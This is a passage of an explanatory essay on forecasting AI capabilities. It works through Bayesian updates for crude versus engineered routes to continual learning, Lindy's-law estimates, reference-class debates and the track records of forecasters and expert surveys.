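The linear algebra experiment would be informative if researchers ran it with two versions of the same model. One would keep its weights fixed and have the textbooks, unlimited time and unlimited room for notes. The other would also train on the textbooks and on exercises it had written. Both would answer new questions whose answers a program can check. A third model, with linear algebra in its original training data, would show whether a network of that size can answer them.

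| Fixed weights, with notes | Weights updated by ordinary training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds or fails | Byrnes is wrong about fixed weights |
| Fails | Succeeds | The weights have to change, but a simple method can change them |
| Fails | Fails | Current methods lack something, at least at this scale |

A failure in the first column would be much stronger evidence if developers had first trained the model to write useful notes, since that is the mechanism Alex proposed.

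Removing linear algebra from the data would be difficult because physics, statistics and computer graphics all use it heavily. Any that remained would make success look more impressive than it was. An easier version could use an invented subject, with a chain of concepts that researchers can make as long as they like. If Byrnes is right, the longest chain a frozen model can handle should depend mainly on its number of layers, and notes should add little. Researchers would also need to test models of several sizes.

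Byrnes has suggested a simpler test of the claim about imitation. Researchers would train a network on records of a game-playing system's progress but cut the records off well before the system finished learning. If the network then played better than the system does anywhere in those records, by discovering strategies of its own, it would have learned how to learn.

None of these experiments would directly answer Patel's question about the video editor. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, argues that most tests of AI agents measure what the agents can do but not how much they learn. To answer Patel's question, a company could give an agent six months of real work, then compare it with a fresh copy on new tasks from the same job. Testing the agent again without its notes would show how much of the improvement came from them.

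## How should a forecaster divide probability between crude and engineered routes?

Testing an agent after six months as Patel's video editor would show whether it had learned on the job, but a forecaster has to give a number before anyone runs the test. "Will the crude approach work?" is a poor question to start from, because "no" covers very different futures. A small change might fix the problem within a year, a large engineering project might fix it later, or nothing might work for decades. It helps to keep these apart:

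1. Fix the capability and the date.
2. List four outcomes, according to what gets there first: the crude approach, the crude approach with one addition, an engineered approach, or nothing in time.
3. Give each outcome a starting probability based on comparable cases.
4. Adjust for what is special about this case, including any structural argument.
5. Check that the four probabilities add up to 1.

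The capability needs a precise definition because forecasts depend heavily on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but labour to be fully automated only by 2116. Different wordings of the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

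For the video editor, the forecaster could set the date at the end of 2029 and define the capability by comparing an agent that has six months' experience of one client with a fresh copy. The experienced agent would have to do better on new work for that client, by at least half as much as a human editor would improve with the same experience. Notes, a long context window and occasional retraining would count as the crude approach, nightly weight updates would count as one addition to it, and a system with several purpose-built kinds of memory would count as engineered.

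The forecaster should write down the boundary between crude and engineered routes in advance. After o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, for example, a believer in scale could describe its reinforcement learning as further scaling, while a sceptic could describe it as a new method.

Adding up the probabilities catches a common mistake. Someone who considers each route separately might give the crude approach 50%, the crude approach with one addition 40% and an engineered approach 40%, which totals 130% even before counting the chance that all of them fail. Those could be reasonable estimates of whether each route can work, since several might, but they can't all be right as estimates of which route will work first, because only one can be first.

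### Adjusting for a structural argument

Suppose the starting probabilities are 30% for the crude approach, 20% for the crude approach plus one addition, 10% for an engineered approach and 40% for nothing working in time. The 30% might be the average of two sets of comparable cases, in which crude approaches won 10% and 50% of the time. Re-tests of published results are a poor source for this number, because somebody had already solved those problems. Plentiful data or feedback that is easy to get would be a reason to start above 30%.

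The forecaster then reads a persuasive argument that the crude approach can't work. How far the 30% should fall depends on how often people make equally persuasive arguments against methods that later succeed. Suppose a forecaster would hear such an objection 80% of the time when the method fails and 40% of the time when it works. In 1,000 such cases, the method works in 300, and the forecaster hears an objection in 120 of them. It fails in 700, with an objection in 560. The method therefore works in 120 of the 680 cases with an objection, or about 18%.

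The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the objection if the method works / chance if it fails)

The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.40/0.80 gives 0.21, which is again a probability of about 18%.

A theorem that applies is much stronger evidence, because people can rarely produce one against a method that works. If we replace the 40% with 2%, to allow for misreading the theorem's conditions, the method works in only 6 of the 566 cases with an objection, and the estimate falls to about 1%.

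The estimate therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. People who find an argument convincing tend to consider how well it would explain a failure and forget to ask how often similar arguments have been wrong.

A forecaster who would lower the estimate after hearing a persuasive objection also has to raise it when a serious search finds none. The method works in 180 of the 320 cases with no persuasive objection, so the estimate should rise to 56%.

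Repetition of an argument shouldn't count as new evidence. If ten people repeat Byrnes's argument about frozen weights, a forecaster should update on it only once. Halving the odds for each person would take the estimate from 30% to 0.04%.

The starting probability still matters after the adjustment. The objection that lowers 30% to 18% would lower 10% to 5% and 50% to 33%, so two forecasters who agree completely about the argument can still give very different probabilities.

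### Where the lost probability should go

The objection lowered the crude approach's probability by 12 percentage points. If the objection were equally likely under each of the other three outcomes, they would share those points in proportion to their starting probabilities, and "none in time" would get 7 of the 12.

But a persuasive objection usually names a specific obstacle, which gives engineers something to work on. If a small change is going to be enough, it must remove a specific obstacle, and somebody will probably have pointed that obstacle out. When nothing works in time, the causes are often more diffuse, such as many small errors or a lack of money, and a clear argument is less likely. The table's figures reflect this difference but keep an 80% overall chance of hearing the objection when the crude approach fails.

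| Outcome | Start | Chance of hearing the objection | After a persuasive objection | After a theorem that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude approach | 30% | 40% (2% for a theorem) | 18% | 1% |
| Crude approach with one addition | 20% | 95% | 28% | 34% |
| Engineered approach | 10% | 90% | 13% | 16% |
| None in time | 40% | 70% | 41% | 49% |

Nearly two-thirds of the probability lost to the persuasive objection now goes to "one addition", and only about one percentage point goes to "none in time". This has happened in practice, as when chain of thought got around the Transformer's fixed number of layers. But famous successes make it seem more common than it is, so the 95% is a judgement.

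The content of the objection can reverse the result. A forecaster who agrees with Byrnes that nobody has found the necessary learning algorithm should expect to hear his objection most often when nothing will work in time. That forecaster might put the chance of hearing it at 70% for one addition, 70% for an engineered approach and about 88% for "none in time". The crude approach then still gets 18%, but one addition gets only 21% and "none in time" gets 51%.

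### How large would a new paradigm have to be?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI forecasting, made a similar point about timing in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He argues that even if language models can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI), AGI isn't necessarily far away. Whether it is depends on how different the next method has to be.

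He lists the major advances that led to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the language model, which would take an advance about as large as the Transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized deep learning, wants to combine it with something else, which might take an advance as large as deep learning itself.

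To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The version that matches his numbers is

chance of a change within *x* years = *x* / (*t* + *x*)

The Transformer was nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander notes that people who believe in language models expect AGI to take about that long anyway.

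He also thinks the labs would react quickly if scaling stopped improving language models. They have little reason to bet on an untested method now, but after a stall he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he says most of those years were spent scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

This is a good reason to take "one addition" seriously, especially because the two most recent landmarks on his list are additions to language models. The 25% has much weaker support. On his list, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. In 2009 the formula would have put the chance of the next landmark within a year at 1/43, or about 2%, and the landmark arrived that year. The formula may be right on average over many trends, but one short list can't show whether it suits AI research.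 Alexander expects new methods to come faster than the formula implies, because the number of researchers has grown so much.

An advance as large as the Transformer also might not supply the missing ability. If half of such advances would, the 25% falls to about 12%, and allowing for the time needed to develop one would lower it further. Existing ideas help only if the right one is among them, which Byrnes doubts.

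### Forecasting a trend without understanding it

Alexander's other essay that month, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, is about the saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out. He accepts that growth must end but says people are bad at guessing when. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasts kept predicting that growth in solar power would too. In early 2026, a Wharton business school team fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons, and the next model released was far above it.

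Alexander recommends modelling whatever drives the trend, as one can with an epidemic, and falling back on Lindy's law when that isn't possible. If the era of scaling began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so it should last about seven more, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Seven years is the median under this formula, though Alexander calls it an average. Very long continuations are likely enough to make the average infinite.

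The estimated chance that the trend ends within two years depends heavily on the start date the forecaster chooses. It is 11% if the trend starts with deep learning in 2010, and 50% if it starts with reasoning models in 2024.

Forecasters also know something about AI. If the compute used for notable models kept growing 4.1 times a year for seven more years, it would be about 20,000 times larger. The cost of the chips and electricity is a specific reason to expect slower growth in compute, though better algorithms could make up for some of the slowdown.

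He also chose all his examples because the people who predicted flattening were wrong. He does mention one trend that flattened, the airspeed record, which has stood since engineers reached the limits of the last engine design anyone was willing to pay for.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level. That may be fair in a debate, but a forecaster has to estimate all four probabilities. The trend could also continue without settling the question, because time horizons might double several more times on tasks that fit in a context window while agents still learn very little from six months with a client.

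### Reference classes and inside views

Lindy's law is an extreme case of the "outside view", which means predicting from the record of similar cases (a "reference class") and ignoring the details of the case at hand. Structural arguments belong to the "inside view", which means reasoning from how the thing works. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, debated the two at length in public in 2008. Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the start of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky thought those events had different causes and were weak evidence about a machine that could improve its own design.

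Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are a good guide when the next one has the same causes, as with a student who always finishes essays late. For something new, people can pick whichever class of past cases supports their view. One person compares AI to earlier over-hyped technologies, another compares it to the evolution of human intelligence, and neither can show that the other's class is wrong. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis".

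An outside view can also fail badly. In 2012 Hanson reported asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human ability in 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, so he estimated that the rest would take two to four centuries at the same rate. Machines have since reached human level on many tests in language and vision. The inside view did little better at predicting the route. Hanson expected progress to come from slowly accumulating knowledge and tools, and Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights, but neither foresaw how far a fairly plain network trained on web text would get.

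Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes a third position, which is to extrapolate measured trends. He expects them to be fairly smooth, because when something is valuable, many people are already working on it and a worse version usually comes first. In late 2021 he and Yudkowsky chose a prediction they disagreed on, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. An AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky's view, since it left more room for sudden jumps. But a twofold difference between their forecasts only doubles the odds in his favour, which isn't enough to settle which method is better.

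The four-outcome procedure takes its starting odds from comparable cases and then adjusts them using the structural argument. The best way to avoid reference class tennis is to do the calculation with several classes and report the range, even if it is as wide as 5% to 33%.

### The forecasters' record

Many more people gave probabilities for the Olympiad in a tournament held between June and October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers its 169 participants, who were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, these are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

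| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. Better language models raised all the scores together, so these are not four independent mistakes. In 2026 the institute added that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

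Forecasters can also be too optimistic about technology. The same people underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

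Self-driving cars are the best-known case in AI of optimists predicting success too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020. At that point the more engineered approach was ahead. Waymo used laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relied mainly on cameras and learned networks.

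These cases differ partly in how much an error matters. A model can get 10% of its exam questions wrong and still set a record, but a car that makes a serious mistake on 10% of its trips is useless. A forecaster could reasonably assign a higher probability than the experts do for a test with checkable answers, and a lower one than the optimists do for a product that has to work almost every time. Patel's editor falls between the two because a bad cut wastes time but doesn't hurt anyone.

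The tournament also gives some support to Christiano's habit of extrapolating. Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm either. That comparison covers all 38 questions that had resolved. Many of them were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so extrapolation may do less well where a new method matters. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about the long-term risks.

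### What expert surveys add

People who doubt the crude approach often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025 with its report on the future of AI research. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun's view that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI, though the survey question covered all current approaches, not just language models.

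The AAAI (2025) sample was 475 people, about 20% of them students. Most (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% figure may come from far fewer than 475 people.

The 76% is the share of respondents who think the crude approach is unlikely to succeed, so it doesn't imply a 24% chance of success. If each of them put the chance at 20% and everyone else put it at 60%, the average would be about 30%. The question also had no date and didn't cover what would work instead. The result is therefore evidence about the probability of the crude approach working, but it doesn't help divide the remaining probability between one addition, an engineered approach and nothing working in time.

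The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel behind the study saw specific gaps, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. If only one of these is an obstacle, the survey result doesn't rule out a small addition that soon fixes it. If all of them are, an engineered approach becomes more likely.

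Many researchers in the survey also expected reasoning to need an engineered route. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed to reach human level would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The gold-medal Olympiad proofs in ordinary prose came four months after the survey was published. They are evidence against the majority view but don't refute it, because the training behind them is only partly known and human-level reasoning covers much more than contest mathematics.

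Researchers have previously misjudged which approaches would drive AI progress. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded, and they could choose several approaches. Cognitive science came first (47.9%), ahead of neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). The last three have since driven most of the progress. Still, 32.5% chose methods that were completely unknown at the time, and such a method might yet contribute. Respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with when they expected such machines to arrive, which suggests that many had never connected their view of the method to their view of the date.

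### Deciding what to try

A method can be worth trying even if its chance of success is low enough to bet against. Suppose a crude attempt takes one week and an engineered system, which is sure to work, takes 20. If the crude attempt has a 10% chance of success, trying it first takes an expected 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 weeks, one less than building the engineered system straight away. The crude attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is greater than the time it takes divided by the time the engineered system takes, which here is 1/20, or 5%. If the crude attempt took five weeks, it would need a chance of more than 25%.

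This leaves out what people learn from a failure. As with Cunningham's plain programs, a failed crude attempt can reveal the obstacle that one addition has to remove. It also gives a baseline that the engineered system should beat. This advantage is smaller when only a full-scale training run would be informative.

A lab can sensibly spend billions scaling up a method that it expects to fail. If success would be worth 50 times the cost of the attempt, a 10% chance of success is worth five times the cost. A forecaster who treats the spending as a sign of better-than-even confidence will assign too high a probability to the crude approach.

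People preparing for a new ability need another number. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting with military planning, in which people prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are. They recommend deciding in advance what would trigger a reassessment, such as an AI system finishing a software project of several weeks on its own.

For this purpose, which route succeeds often matters less than whether any route succeeds in time. In the table, the three successful outcomes add up to 60% at the start, 59% after the persuasive objection and 51% after the theorem. Although the crude approach fell from 30% to 1%, the chance of having the ability by the end of 2029 fell by only nine points. If the missing piece is something nobody has invented, as Byrnes believes, the persuasive objection alone lowers the total to about 49%. So the planner should spend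 less time on whether the crude approach will fail and more on whether anyone already has a plausible fix.
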